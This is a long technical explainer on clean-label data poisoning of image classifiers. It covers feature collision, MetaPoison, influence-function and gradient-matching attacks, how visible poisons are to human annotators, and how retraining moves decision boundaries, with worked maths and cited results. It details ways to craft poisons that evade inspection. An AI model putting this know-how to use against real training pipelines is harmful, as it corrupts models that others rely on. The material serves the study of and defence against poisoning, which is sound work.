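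Choose the poisons P that minimise ℓ(t, base class; θ*(P)),

where θ*(P) = the weights that minimise the training loss on the clean images and P together

Here ℓ is the loss on the target image when it is labeled as the base class, so a low value means the attack has worked. This is a bilevel (two-level) problem, in which the outer problem is the attacker's and the inner one is the victim's.

Solving the poisoning problem exactly would mean retraining the network for every candidate set of poisons. To improve the poisons by gradient descent, the attacker would have to trace the effect of each pixel through every step of the victim's training. Huang and colleagues estimate about 100,000 steps for their CIFAR-10 experiments, and numerical errors grow with each step. The attacker also doesn't know the random starting weights or the order of the training images, so an exact solution for one training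 run might fail in the next.

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes an early attempt to compute poisons by differentiating through training. The method runs a shortened training and then reverses it step by step to recover the gradient. According to Huang and colleagues, this works against simple models but not against deep networks. Computing power and methods have since improved. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) presents a way to compute gradients through an entire training run and uses it to make poisons that lower a network's overall accuracy rather than target a single image. These poisons did an order of magnitude better than the best earlier attack of their kind.

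Feature collision avoids solving the inner problem by assuming that training will put the target image in the same class as the poison. Huang and colleagues call this a heuristic, and it works well only while f stays nearly constant. Three other methods keep the victim's training in the calculation but simplify it in different ways.

MetaPoison, by Huang and colleagues, simulates only the next two training steps and adjusts the poisons to lower the target's loss after those steps. It averages the result over 24 networks at different stages of training so that the poisons do not depend on one set of weights.

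### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect of an altered training image without retraining. They use influence functions, a technique from statistics for calculating how a fitted model would change if one data point changed slightly. If the attacker changes the pixels of a training image z by Δx, the loss on the target image changes by approximately

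Δℓ ≈ −(1/n) · ∇ℓ(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · [∇ₓ∇ℓ(z)] · Δx

Here n is the number of training images, and ∇ without a subscript means the gradient with respect to the weights. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the bracket multiplied by Δx, which is the change in the gradient that the image z contributes to training. H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how strongly the rest of the data constrain the weights, so multiplying by its inverse converts the change in the gradient into a change in the weights. Multiplying by ∇ℓ(t), the gradient of the target's loss, then converts this into a change in the target's loss.

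For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and training minimises the average of ½(θ − x)² over ten numbers x, which makes θ their mean. H is then 1 and the bracket is −1. If one of the numbers increases by 0.5, the formula gives a rise in θ of (1/10) × 0.5 = 0.05, which is exactly how much the mean rises.

Koh and Liang took an image already in the dog-and-fish training set and used the formula to find which way to change each pixel to raise the loss on the target image under its true label. With two classes, raising this loss pushes the model's prediction for the target towards the other class. They changed every pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction, brought the image back within the limit, retrained the last layer, and repeated the process 100 times. Altering one training image was enough to make the model misclassify 57% of the test images they attacked.

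The earlier work required the altered image to round to the same 8-bit values as the original, so saving it as an ordinary 8-bit picture would erase the alteration. Shafahi and colleagues adopted a limit of 2 out of 255 to be consistent with that work, but their limit is looser.

This objective does not include features, but the attack still changed them a great deal. Koh and Liang compared the size of the alterations with the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. The alterations were less than 1% of that distance when measured in pixels, but about equal to it when measured in Inception's features.

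Inverting the Hessian directly is difficult because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of weights. A last layer with 2,048 weights takes about nine billion operations, which a computer can do quickly, but a network with ten million weights takes about 10²¹. Koh and Liang avoid the full inversion by approximating the products they need. The theory also assumes that training has found the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is reasonable for a last layer on frozen features but not for a whole network.

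Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, extended the approach to whole networks with an approximation of the Hessian that takes less compute. For each attack, they altered 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and reran only the last of ten training epochs. The network gave the attacker's chosen class in 37% of attempts, up from 10% before the attack. The starting figure was 10% because they tried all ten classes for every image, including the one the network already predicted. If the predictions in those cases stayed the same, the attack succeeded in about 30% of the rest. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that Infusion changes behaviour reliably only in image classifiers, and that its effect in language models and other transformers shrinks as training goes on.

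### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, start from the shortcut that the threat model forbids, adding the target image itself with the label "fish". They look for correctly labelled poisons that produce the same gradient in training as that mislabelled image would. Only the direction has to match, because the size of gradients varies widely during training. The quantity to minimise is

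B = 1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖)

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss on the target image labelled with the base class, and gₚ is the sum of the poisons' gradients with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two. If gₜ = (3, 4) and gₚ = (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and B is 0.04. A gₚ of (0.4, 0.3) gives the same B, although it is ten times smaller. If gₚ is (−4, 3), the two are at right angles and B is 1.

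The attacker trains one clean network, holds its weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of all the poisons together for 250 steps, clipping them after each step. Geiping and colleagues run this search eight times, each time starting from different random alterations, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest B. They also shift, crop or flip the poisons at random at every step, because victims commonly do this to their training images. In a CIFAR-10 test against a victim that did so, these random changes raised the attack's success rate from 32.5% to 91.25%.

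They also prove that the approach can work. If the gradient of the victim's training loss points less than 90 degrees away from gₜ, a small enough training step also lowers the target's loss, even though the victim never trains on the target image. If this holds throughout training, the network ends at a point where the attacker's loss has levelled off. The proof doesn't show that the attack meets this condition, because the attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of weights, and the victim's network passes through many others. The condition also applies to the gradient of the whole training set, and the poisons supply only part of that gradient. Measurements provide some of the missing evidence. In a network trained on poisoned data, the average cosine stayed positive in every epoch, while in a clean network it turned negative after the first phase of training.

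Gradient matching is closely related to the other methods. Replacing H⁻¹ in Koh and Liang's formula with the identity matrix gives a rule for changing pixels to align the poison's gradient more closely with the target's, which is gradient matching without the correction for size. Feature collision is gradient matching for the last layer alone, because two images with identical features and the same label produce identical gradients in that layer, whatever its weights. If the victim's feature extractor is frozen, a perfect feature collision therefore achieves everything that gradient matching aims for. If every layer can change, the gradient also depends on the earlier layers, where a poison that looks like a fish can still differ greatly from the target dog.

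Geiping and colleagues tested this difference by putting the feature-collision objective into their own program and leaving the rest unchanged. They trained the victim networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 1%. Against an 18-layer network, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts and feature collision in 1.25%. Against a six-layer network, with twice the perturbation limit, gradient matching succeeded in 86.25% and feature collision in 52.5%.

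The better objective need not take long to compute. Each step of gradient matching involves only the poisons and one trained network, and Geiping and colleagues could poison ImageNet in less than four hours on one graphics processor. They estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days. Zheng and Li, in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, avoid second derivatives. They move the weights slightly in the direction that makes the network more likely to assign the target image to the base class, and compute the gradient of the poisons' loss with respect to their pixels before and after the move. The difference between these gradients shows how to change the pixels so that training moves the weights in the same direction. On large networks, their method took about half as long as MetaPoison.

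## Why the poisons look unchanged, and when they do not

A poison must still look like its base class to the person who labels it, and it must not look tampered with. An airplane covered in coloured speckle is still recognisable as an airplane, but the tampering is obvious. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) points out that papers treat "clean-label" as a yes-or-no property and rely on the pixel changes being small instead of asking people. It proposes comparing each poison's label with the one a human would give.

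### How small changes add up

Inception-v3 takes photos of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values between 0 and 1. Suppose the attacker changes every value by 2/255, the limit under which the dog-and-fish attack still worked every time. The length of the whole change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

√268,203 × 2/255 ≈ 4.06

Turning five or six pixels from black to white would give a change of the same length, though a far more visible one.

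The length of the change limits how far a feature can move. If a feature is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1, it moves by the full 4.06 when the signs of the changes match those of the weights. With random signs, it typically moves by about 0.008. Matching the signs makes the change more effective by a factor of 518, the square root of the number of values.

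Small pictures therefore give the attacker less room to hide changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. Changing each value by 8/255 gives a total change of length 1.74, about the same as turning one pixel from black to white. That is less than half the large photo's 4.06, even though each value changes four times as much. To reach 4.06, every value would have to change by about 19/255.

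A real extractor has many layers, and each can enlarge the change it receives. If each of ten layers enlarged the change by half, the change would grow about 58-fold. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Zhu and colleagues note that in ordinarily trained networks this constant is usually large enough for a small change to cause a misclassification.

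Measurements inside networks are consistent with this account. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared features in the last convolutional layer. Many adversarial examples were unusually far from real images of their own class, and the great majority were unusually close to the class the attacker wanted. Sabour and colleagues also converted the features of their altered photos back into pictures. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), these pictures resembled the photo being imitated rather than the altered photo as a person would see it.

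Networks can have this weakness and still handle ordinary photos well. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) observes that the noise needed to fool a network is very unlikely to occur in natural images. Ordinary training and test photos therefore seldom expose the weakness.

### Ways of measuring the change

Researchers can't ask a person to check the image after every step of the search, so they use a formula instead. Each of the common formulas leaves out something that matters to human vision.

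| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | The sum of the squared changes to all pixel values | Whether the change is spread out or concentrated in a few bright specks |
| Per-pixel limit (ε) | The largest change to any one value | Whether the changes form a pattern, and whether they fall on plain or busy areas |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Average brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches | Colour, in the usual version, which uses brightness alone |
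| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Features from several layers of a neural network, weighted to agree with human judgements | Differences between the network and human vision, which the attack exploits |

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), another common measure, is just the squared distance on a different scale. It is calculated by averaging the squared change over all the values and converting the result to decibels, so a higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every value changes by 2/255, the PSNR is 42 decibels. At 8/255 it is 30, and at 25.5/255 it is 20.

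Neither the squared distance nor the per-pixel limit depends on how the changes are arranged in the image. An attacker could change every value by 8/255 with random signs, which produces fine speckle, or choose the signs so that the raised pixels form the silhouette of a dog. Both changes have the same squared distance and the same maximum per-pixel change, but a person is more likely to notice the silhouette.

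SSIM does take account of the background. Suppose noise of size n, unrelated to the picture, falls on a patch whose brightness has a standard deviation of s. With the usual constants, and if the noise leaves the average brightness alone, the patch scores

SSIM = (2s² + 0.0009) / (2s² + n² + 0.0009)

where 1 means identical. For noise of 8/255, a patch of clear sky with s = 0 scores 0.48, while a patch of fur with s = 0.1 scores 0.96. This fits everyday experience, since grain is easy to see in a blue sky and hard to see in fur. However, moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel can also lower the score a good deal, and few people would notice that.

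LPIPS can be misleading for feature collision because it measures similarity using a neural network's features, and the attack changes features while leaving the appearance alone. If the LPIPS network and the attacked network respond to similar things, a poison that looks unchanged can get a high score, which indicates a large difference. An attacker could also add the LPIPS score to the search and lower it directly, without necessarily making the image look better to a person.

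### What a tighter limit costs the attacker

Aghakhani and colleagues measured how the success of bullseye polytope depends on ε. They used five altered pictures of ships to get a picture of a frog classified as a ship. The victims trained a new last layer on 500 pictures, and the attacker did not know the weights of their networks.

| Limit ε, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Same limit out of 255 | Attack success rate | Poisons that the trained network classified as ships |
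|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 4.5% | 96.05% |
| 0.03 | 7.65 | 33% | 82.25% |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 40.43% | 82.87% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 42.5% | 84.45% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 39.75% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 43.25% | 86.1% |

The attack almost always failed at the tightest limit. The network classified nearly all the poisons as ships (last column), so they had probably not moved far from the other ships in feature space. Fitting their labels would then have changed the boundary around the frog very little.

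Loosening the limit from 0.01 to 0.03 helped the attack a lot, but going beyond 0.05 brought no clear gain. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the poisons stopped getting closer to surrounding the target at about that point. The remaining attacks failed because the victim's training set contained ordinary frogs very close to the target frog in feature space, and these kept the target in the right class however much the attacker altered the ships. Using more poisons worked better than altering each one more. With ten poisons and a limit of 0.1, the success rate rose to 57.75%.

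The main experiments in that paper used a limit of 0.1, as Zhu and colleagues had. Going by the table, a limit of 0.05 would have lowered the attack's success rate by only about two percentage points, so much of the visible noise in such poisons may have been unnecessary.

A limit of 2.55/255 nearly stopped this attack, but the dog-and-fish attack always succeeded at 2/255 under very different conditions. In the dog-and-fish experiment, Shafahi and colleagues knew the extractor exactly, the classifier had two classes instead of ten, and the photos were much larger. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a limit of 2.55/255 allows a change of length 0.55, about a seventh of the 4.06 that 2/255 allows on the larger photos.

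Schwarzschild and colleagues reran published attacks on CIFAR-10 with changes to each pixel value limited to 8/255. Under this limit, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%. The success rate of convex polytope, the predecessor of bullseye polytope, fell from 88% to 80% when the limit tightened from 25.5/255, but with 100 trials for each figure, that drop could be chance.

This contrast comes more from the two set-ups than from the two attacks. The convex polytope victim trained only a new last layer, while the feature collision victim retrained every layer. To work despite this retraining, each of the 50 feature collision poisons carried a faint overlay of the target image at 30% opacity, with no per-pixel limit. Such an overlay can change a pixel value by up to 76 out of 255. It stays within the new limit of 8 only where the two pictures already differ by less than 27, so the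 limit ruled out most of the overlay. Keeping the changes small only slightly weakens an attack on a frozen feature extractor, but it removes almost all the effect of an attack that relies on overlays.

### Poisons that look wrong

Shafahi and colleagues describe their dog and fish poisons as "visually indistinguishable" from the base image, and print examples. Poisons from the CIFAR-10 experiments can look much worse. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a feature-collision poison made from a cat that is no longer recognisable as a cat, and a convex polytope poison made from an airplane that is extremely noisy. They made both with the original papers' settings.

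A labeller would still recognise the airplane and label it correctly, but might wonder about the noise. The cat picture doesn't work as a clean-label poison, because a labeller who can't tell what it shows has no reason to label it "cat".

The attacks' settings explain much of the visible damage. The squared-distance penalty in the original attack does not limit how much any pixel can change, and an attacker can always weaken it to get a closer collision. The convex polytope attack did set a limit, but a loose one of 25.5/255 per color value. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by that much moves it about the same Euclidean distance as turning ten of its 1,024 pixels from black to white.

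Zhu and colleagues saw a different defect in their poisons, the outline of the target. When they altered photos of hooks to collide with a photo of a fish, a fish's tail appeared in one hook photo and almost a whole fish in another. They warn that human workers would notice these shapes.

Their explanation starts with the number of conditions a collision imposes. An ordinary adversarial example only has to raise the score of one class, and many faint patterns will do that. A feature collision has to match every entry in the target's list of features, which puts hundreds or thousands of conditions on a single image. If the attacker wants the collision to hold in several substitute networks, each network adds its own list.

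The more networks in which a poison must match the target's features, the less freedom it has to look different from the target. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhu and colleagues used 18 substitute networks. Even if each had only 512 features, the poison would have to meet 9,216 conditions with 3,072 pixel values. In general, no image meets more conditions than it has adjustable values, except the target itself, which matches its own features in every network. The search can therefore reduce all the mismatches together by making the poison look more like the target.

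The number of pixels can't be the whole explanation, because the hook and fish photos came from a collection of web photos and had far more pixels to adjust. A second reason is that networks trained on similar data respond to some of the same visible features. Speckle tuned to one network may have no effect on another, but the shape of a fish's tail is likely to count as evidence of a fish in all of them. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) give some support to this idea in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*. They designed an attack whose perturbations contain regular patterns that people can recognise, and they argue from this that networks differ less from human perception than adversarial examples suggest.

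The convex polytope attack relaxes the conditions by requiring only a weighted average of the poisons' features to match the target, so five poisons can jointly meet conditions that each would otherwise have to meet alone. Zhu and colleagues saw almost no trace of the target in these poisons, even with the same per-pixel limit ε. The visible difference between two sets of poisons made under the same limit is direct evidence that the limit alone does not determine how a poison looks. But the noisy airplane that Schwarzschild and colleagues printed was also a convex polytope poison, so removing the target's outline does not remove the noise.

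### Whether inspectors notice

The most cited study on this question is in *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which mainly proposes a way to find clean training data. The researchers built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Each set contained 100 poisons from one attack, and the poisons replaced the same pictures in every set. The researchers recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies, and each annotator inspected only one set so that nobody could learn from an earlier one. A web page showed each picture with its label, and the annotator decided whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

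| What the attack changes | Attacks | Annotators | Poisons missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 3 | 8.33% |
| Label and picture | 10 | 30 | 10.8% |
| Picture only | 5 | 15 | over 86% |

Annotators were good at catching wrong labels but poor at catching altered pictures. They flagged about 14% of the poisons, but they also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures, so they did only slightly better than chance. If false alarms were equally common in the sets with altered pictures, a victim who deleted everything a typical annotator flagged would lose about 82 good pictures and keep about 86 poisons.

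The 86% figure comes from only 15 of the 48 annotators and five of the 16 attacks. All five were clean-label backdoors, and three of them were versions of one attack, Narcissus. None was feature collision, even though Zeng and colleagues give it as an example of an attack that changes only the picture and tested automated defences against it. The closest was the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, which also works by matching features. *SAGE* nevertheless cites the result as showing that inspection is unreliable for "precisely the attacks we study", which include feature collision and bullseye polytope.

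The result probably carries over to poisons with small changes. The standard version of Narcissus can change each pixel value by up to 16/255, twice the limit that Schwarzschild and colleagues set, and the annotators were looking for poisons, unlike people doing ordinary labelling. It is weak evidence about a poison with the outline of a fish in it. Zeng and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, and they leave open how resolution affects the result. A larger photo shows more detail in which to spot a flaw, but it also lets the attacker make smaller changes.

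*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a more recent test that included larger pictures. Twenty participants had to pick the one poison out of groups of five images, with 200 groups from each of three collections, two of them high-resolution. Although the researchers had told participants what backdoor triggers typically look like, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, which is wrong 80% of the time. Everyone had to pick one image from every group, so the result does not depend on how cautious a participant was about flagging pictures. These poisons also came from a backdoor attack.

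In at least one study, people have inspected actual feature collisions. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) poisons the data that teaches image generators what people like. Each label in this data records which of two images an annotator prefers, so the attack works only if annotators choose the altered image on their own. Three annotators judged each of 120 pairs and preferred the altered image in 91.67%. In a second task they flagged 0.83% of the altered images, or one in 120, although the images had middling similarity scores (SSIM of about 0.90 and LPIPS of about 0.22).

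The paper calls this evidence limited. One flag in 120 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and even a low rate matters to an attacker who needs many poisons. If inspectors flag each poison independently with a probability of 0.83%, the chance that they flag at least one of 50 is about 34%. If the probability is 4%, that chance rises to 87%. A single flag may still not expose the attack, since inspectors who also flag 9% of clean pictures would have trouble telling it from the many false alarms.

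Poisons could also be easier to spot when seen together. Shafahi and colleagues expect an auditor to miss their overlaid poisons if the auditor doesn't know the target or see all the poisons side by side. A faint bird that looks like a smudge in one dog photo is harder to dismiss when it appears in 50 of them. The annotators in the *META-SIFT* study judged pictures one at a time, and backdoor poisons need not share a hidden picture.

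Larger and better-designed studies are needed for firmer answers. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people notice adversarial images, reports that earlier human studies of attacks without a norm limit produced no statistically significant findings. The original squared-distance version of feature collision has no per-pixel limit either, so only human judgement can establish that its poisons look normal. For attacks that do have a limit, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) has a useful design in which each participant judged ten pictures, each shown once unaltered and once at limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255, for a total of 50 images. Repeating this with feature-collision poisons would show at what limit people begin to notice them.

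## What retraining does with the poisons

The attacker has no control over training once the poisons are in the training set. If the feature extractor is frozen, retraining can put the target image in the base class only by moving the decision boundary. If every layer can change, the boundary hardly moves, and the attack works only if retraining shifts the target's features.

### How close the poison must be to the target

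Suppose the victim freezes the extractor and trains a last layer for two classes. The classifier answers "fish" when the fish score is higher than the dog score, so only the difference between the scores matters. With w for w_fish − w_dog and b for b_fish − b_dog, the difference for an image x is

s(x) = w · f(x) + b

If training fits the poison p to its label, "fish", its score s(p), or s for short, is positive. The target image t then has the score

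s(t) = s + w · (f(t) − f(p))

The last term comes from the gap between the two images in feature space. It lowers the target's score most when the gap points in the opposite direction to w. In that case it equals −‖w‖d, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and d is the feature distance between poison and target. The target's score is therefore at least s − ‖w‖d, and the classifier is certain to answer "fish" if

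d < s / ‖w‖

The right-hand side is the distance from the poison to the decision boundary. Doubling every weight doubles both s and ‖w‖ and leaves that distance unchanged, so high confidence in the poison doesn't by itself make the attack more reliable. With more than two classes, the base class has to score higher than every other class. Each of the other classes has its own w and s, and the right-hand side becomes the smallest of the resulting distances.

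Suppose ordinary dogs have the features (−1, 0), ordinary fish have (1, 0), and the target is an unusual dog at (−1, 1). A clean classifier with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 gives the target a score of −1 and classifies it as a dog. Retraining adds a poison labelled "fish" at (−1, 1), the same point as the target. The smallest weights that give every fish, including the poison, a score of at least 1 and every ordinary dog a score of at most −1 are now w = (1, 2), with b still 0. Ordinary dogs still score −1 and ordinary fish still score 1, but the target now scores 1 and is classified as a fish.

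Here s / ‖w‖ is 1/√5, or about 0.45. A target 0.4 away from the poison would be classified as a fish, whatever its direction from the poison. A target 0.6 away could be classified as either. At (−1, 0.4) it scores −0.2 and stays a dog, but if the gap runs parallel to the boundary, it still scores 1 and is classified as a fish. A distance below s / ‖w‖ is therefore sufficient for the attack to succeed, but not necessary.

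### The dog-and-fish experiment

Shafahi and colleagues tested this case on the frozen Inception-v3. They first removed every test photo that also appeared in the training set, because using the same picture as both base and target would make the attack trivial. That left 698 dogs and 401 fish. They attacked each of these 1,099 photos separately. For each attack, they made one poison from a test photo of the other class, added it to the 1,800 training photos, and trained a new last layer from random weights for 100 epochs.

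All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%, so most targets ended up well past the decision boundary. The clean classifier's accuracy of 99.5% implies that it already misclassified five or six of the targets, too few to affect the result.

The distance condition probably cannot explain this success on its own. Shafahi and colleagues normally stopped the search once the feature distance was below 3, and they report an average training loss below 0.00001, so the total loss over 1,801 photos is below 0.018. Even if all of that loss came from the poison, the classifier would give the poison's label a probability above 98%, which corresponds to a score of about 4. With that score, a distance of 3 guarantees success only if the weight vector is shorter than about 1.3.

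The weight vector was probably longer. Koh and Liang trained a last layer on Inception features for the same two animals, and in a copy of their notebook on notebook.community, its weight vector has a length of 4.04. With weights that long, a gap of 3 in the worst direction would lower the target's score by 12. A gap of the same size in a random direction in the 2,048-dimensional feature space would typically change the score by only 0.27. The attack probably succeeded every time because most of the remaining gap between poison and target lay in directions that barely affect the score.

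### Turning the boundary without losing accuracy

Shafahi and colleagues measured how far the poison moved the boundary by calculating the angle between the weight vectors of classifiers trained with and without the poison. The angle averaged 23 degrees. Most of the rotation happened in the first epoch, so they infer that the attack may work even when the victim's training settings are poor.

The boundary can turn by 23 degrees while accuracy falls by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. In the two-feature example, the boundary turned by 63 degrees and no ordinary photo changed sides, because ordinary dogs and fish all had the same value for the second feature. Changing the weight on that feature affected only the poison and the target. With 2,048 features, there are many directions in which clean photos vary little, and retraining can change the last layer's weights along them to fit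 one odd example with little effect on the rest.

Koh and Liang's influence formula includes the same effect, since the other training images constrain the weights least in the directions where those images vary least.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove the extreme case in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. If a poison points in a direction in which the clean data have no component, a linear model trained with it gives the same outputs on clean data as one trained without it. Their attack is a backdoor, so the attacker also alters the test image, and they do not study whether a defender could spot the poison. The result applies only loosely to feature collision, because a poison that imitates a dog photo must share many features with other dog photos, and some of those may cross the boundary too.

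Part of the 23-degree turn in the boundary may have nothing to do with the poison. Shafahi and colleagues started the last layer from random weights, and even two clean runs with different starting weights would not end at exactly the same boundary. They don't report the angle between two such boundaries.

Koh and Liang's notebook allows a rough check, because its training method finds the single best set of weights, so the starting point should hardly matter. One altered photo lengthened the weight vector from 4.04 to 4.40. The notebook doesn't print the angle between the old and new weights, but if all the extra length came from a direction at right angles to the old weights, the boundary turned by about 23 degrees there too.

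### Comparing 100% with 57%

Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% success rate with the 57% that Koh and Liang reached on the same task, both with one poison per target. Koh and Liang started with 600 test photos and kept the 591 that the clean classifier got right. For each one, they altered one training photo, retrained the last layer and counted a success if the prediction flipped, which happened for 335. Altering two training photos per target raised the rate to 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one of the predictions.

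An earlier version of the paper had much weaker results because it changed the pixels in a single step instead of repeating the calculation. One altered photo flipped only 20 of 592 predictions, although the limit on pixel changes was twice as loose. With 36 altered photos per target, the attack still flipped only 87%.

The two papers define success in nearly the same way, but the conditions differ:

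| | Koh and Liang | Shafahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poison | Alters a photo already in the training set | Adds a new photo |
| Pixel limit | Half a brightness level out of 255 | None in the main test, 2 levels in another |
| Use of the victim's training photos | Needed to calculate the alteration | Not needed |
| Training of the last layer | Penalty on large weights | Training loss driven almost to zero |

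Shafahi and colleagues' method needed less knowledge, which counts in its favour. But the looser pixel limit made their task easier, and the difference in training may have helped too. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can leave an example misclassified when fitting it would require large weights.

Koh and Liang's notebook records an attack on 30 photos of one dog at once, using a single altered fish photo. After retraining, the classifier got 1,799 of the 1,800 training photos right. It missed only the altered photo, giving it a 33% probability of being a fish. Even so, its label for 16 of the 30 dog photos changed to fish. Training on the altered photo had shifted the weights enough to move those 16 photos across the decision boundary, but not enough to put the altered photo on the fish side.

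The poison's score s is negative here, about −0.73, so the distance condition guarantees nothing. The attack can still work because the influence method does not require the poison to resemble the target. The alteration moved the photo by 11.1 in feature space but brought it only 0.3 closer to the centre of the dogs.

A feature-collision poison would have done worse in this situation. Its target has nearly the same features as the poison, so the two tend to get nearly the same score. If the retrained classifier still labels the poison a dog, it will usually label the target a dog too. Feature collision might therefore have fallen short of 100% against Koh and Liang's classifier. The comparison shows that a collision is a very effective attack on a last layer that fits every training example, but not how much of the 43-point gap comes from the method.

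### When the last layer can fit every photo

Shafahi and colleagues say themselves that 100% is not generally achievable with a frozen extractor. They attribute their result to a simple count. The last layer had 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 training photos to fit. Fitting photo i exactly means solving one equation,

w · f(xᵢ) = yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for a fish and −1 for a dog. A system with more unknowns than equations normally has infinitely many solutions, and this holds for any choice of labels. The last layer can therefore give the poison the label "fish" even though it lies among the dogs.

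The equations are guaranteed to have a solution only if the photos' lists of features are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The paper states a weaker condition, that no photo appears twice, which is not quite enough. Suppose three photos lie at equal intervals along a straight line in feature space, with the labels dog, fish and dog. No flat boundary can separate the middle one from the outer two. Real photos will usually be linearly independent as long as there are fewer photos than features.

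For several classes, the paper's supplement gives a looser limit. It multiplies the number of features by the number of classes C, because each class has its own weights:

number of training photos ≤ 2,048 × C

Shafahi and colleagues argue that extra classes may even help the attacker. With three classes, the last layer could fit any 6,144 photos if each photo required only one equation. But with C classes, fixing all of a photo's scores takes C equations. The layer also has C times as many weights, so the limit stays at 2,048 photos.

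The looser formula also overcounts in the two-class case, where it gives 4,096. The main paper correctly counts 2,048 for the same classifier, because only the difference between the two weight vectors affects the answer. A third class, for cats, would add 2,048 weights, but none of them would help separate dogs from fish.

One feature and three classes (dog, fish and cat) are enough to show the failure. The looser formula allows three photos, but the last layer cannot fit three photos with feature values 1, 2 and 3 and labels dog, fish and dog. Each class's score is a linear function of the feature, so if "dog" has the highest score at 1 and 3, it also has the highest score at 2, whatever the weights for "cat".

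The attack can still work without the guarantee, because a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score, which is easier than hitting exact values. A linear classifier can typically fit about twice as many examples as it has weights, even with random labels. Real labels are much easier to fit, since photos of the same animal are already close together in feature space.

The experiment in the supplement is better evidence than the formula. Shafahi and colleagues added 900 cat photos, for a total of 2,700 clean training photos, or 1.3 per feature. Training still fitted all of them. The attack succeeded on all 100 randomly chosen targets, and the clean accuracy was 96.4%. The method therefore works even with more photos than features, at least in an easy task with large photos.

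Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a less favourable ratio, with 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures and a frozen ResNet-18, a common network that produces 512 features. The looser formula would allow 5,120 pictures. The last layer fit 99.98% of the pictures when trained on clean data, but feature collision succeeded only 22% of the time with 25 poisons and 93% of the time with 250, a tenth of the training set. Smaller pictures and a tight limit on pixel changes also made this attack harder, so the drop from 100% can't be attributed to the ratio alone. Still, the results show that a few poisons can often fail even when the last layer is able to fit nearly every clean picture.

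More training photos hinder the attacker in another way. The boundary must pass between the poison and every correctly classified dog, so the distance s / ‖w‖ is smaller than the distance from the poison to the nearest such dog. Each added dog photo may be closer to the target and shrink the region that the poison can capture. More photos also leave fewer directions in which the clean data hardly vary, which is why Koh and Liang expected their attack to become harder with a larger training set. In the proof by Peinemann and colleagues, the poison must also be stronger when there are more clean examples, unless these have no component in the poison's direction.

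### What changes when every layer trains

The derivation at the start still holds after end-to-end fine-tuning, but the features in it are those of the retrained network. With f′ for the retrained extractor, the condition becomes

‖f′(t) − f′(p)‖ < s / ‖w‖

The attacker made the distance small under the old extractor f. Nothing requires training to keep it small.

Shafahi and colleagues first tried a single poison against a small version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. They altered a frog image so that its features collided with those of an airplane image, then fine-tuned all the layers for ten epochs. They projected the resulting features onto a two-dimensional plane. One axis ran between the centres of the two classes, and they chose the other so that the plane also contained the direction of the last layer's weights.

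Before fine-tuning, the poison and the target overlapped among the airplanes in feature space. Fine-tuning moved the poison back among the frogs but left the target among the airplanes, and it rotated the decision boundary by only a fraction of a degree.

A made-up extractor with one feature shows why training prefers this solution. Let

f(x) = a·u + c·v

where u describes the visible shape, 1 for an airplane and −1 for a frog, and v is the strength of a faint pixel pattern that ordinary pictures do not contain. Suppose a = 1 and c = 20, and the network answers "airplane" when f is positive. A frog with the pattern at strength 0.1 has the feature −1 + 2 = 1, the same as an airplane. If the extractor is frozen, no last layer can tell them apart.

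If a and c can change, training on the poison with the label "frog" raises a and lowers c. At a = 2.5 and c = 19.85, the poison's feature is about −0.5, so the network classifies it as a frog. The airplane's feature has risen from 1 to 2.5, further from the boundary, and ordinary frogs have moved further away on the other side. This change doesn't raise the loss on any clean picture, whereas moving the boundary past the airplane would misclassify every other airplane as well.

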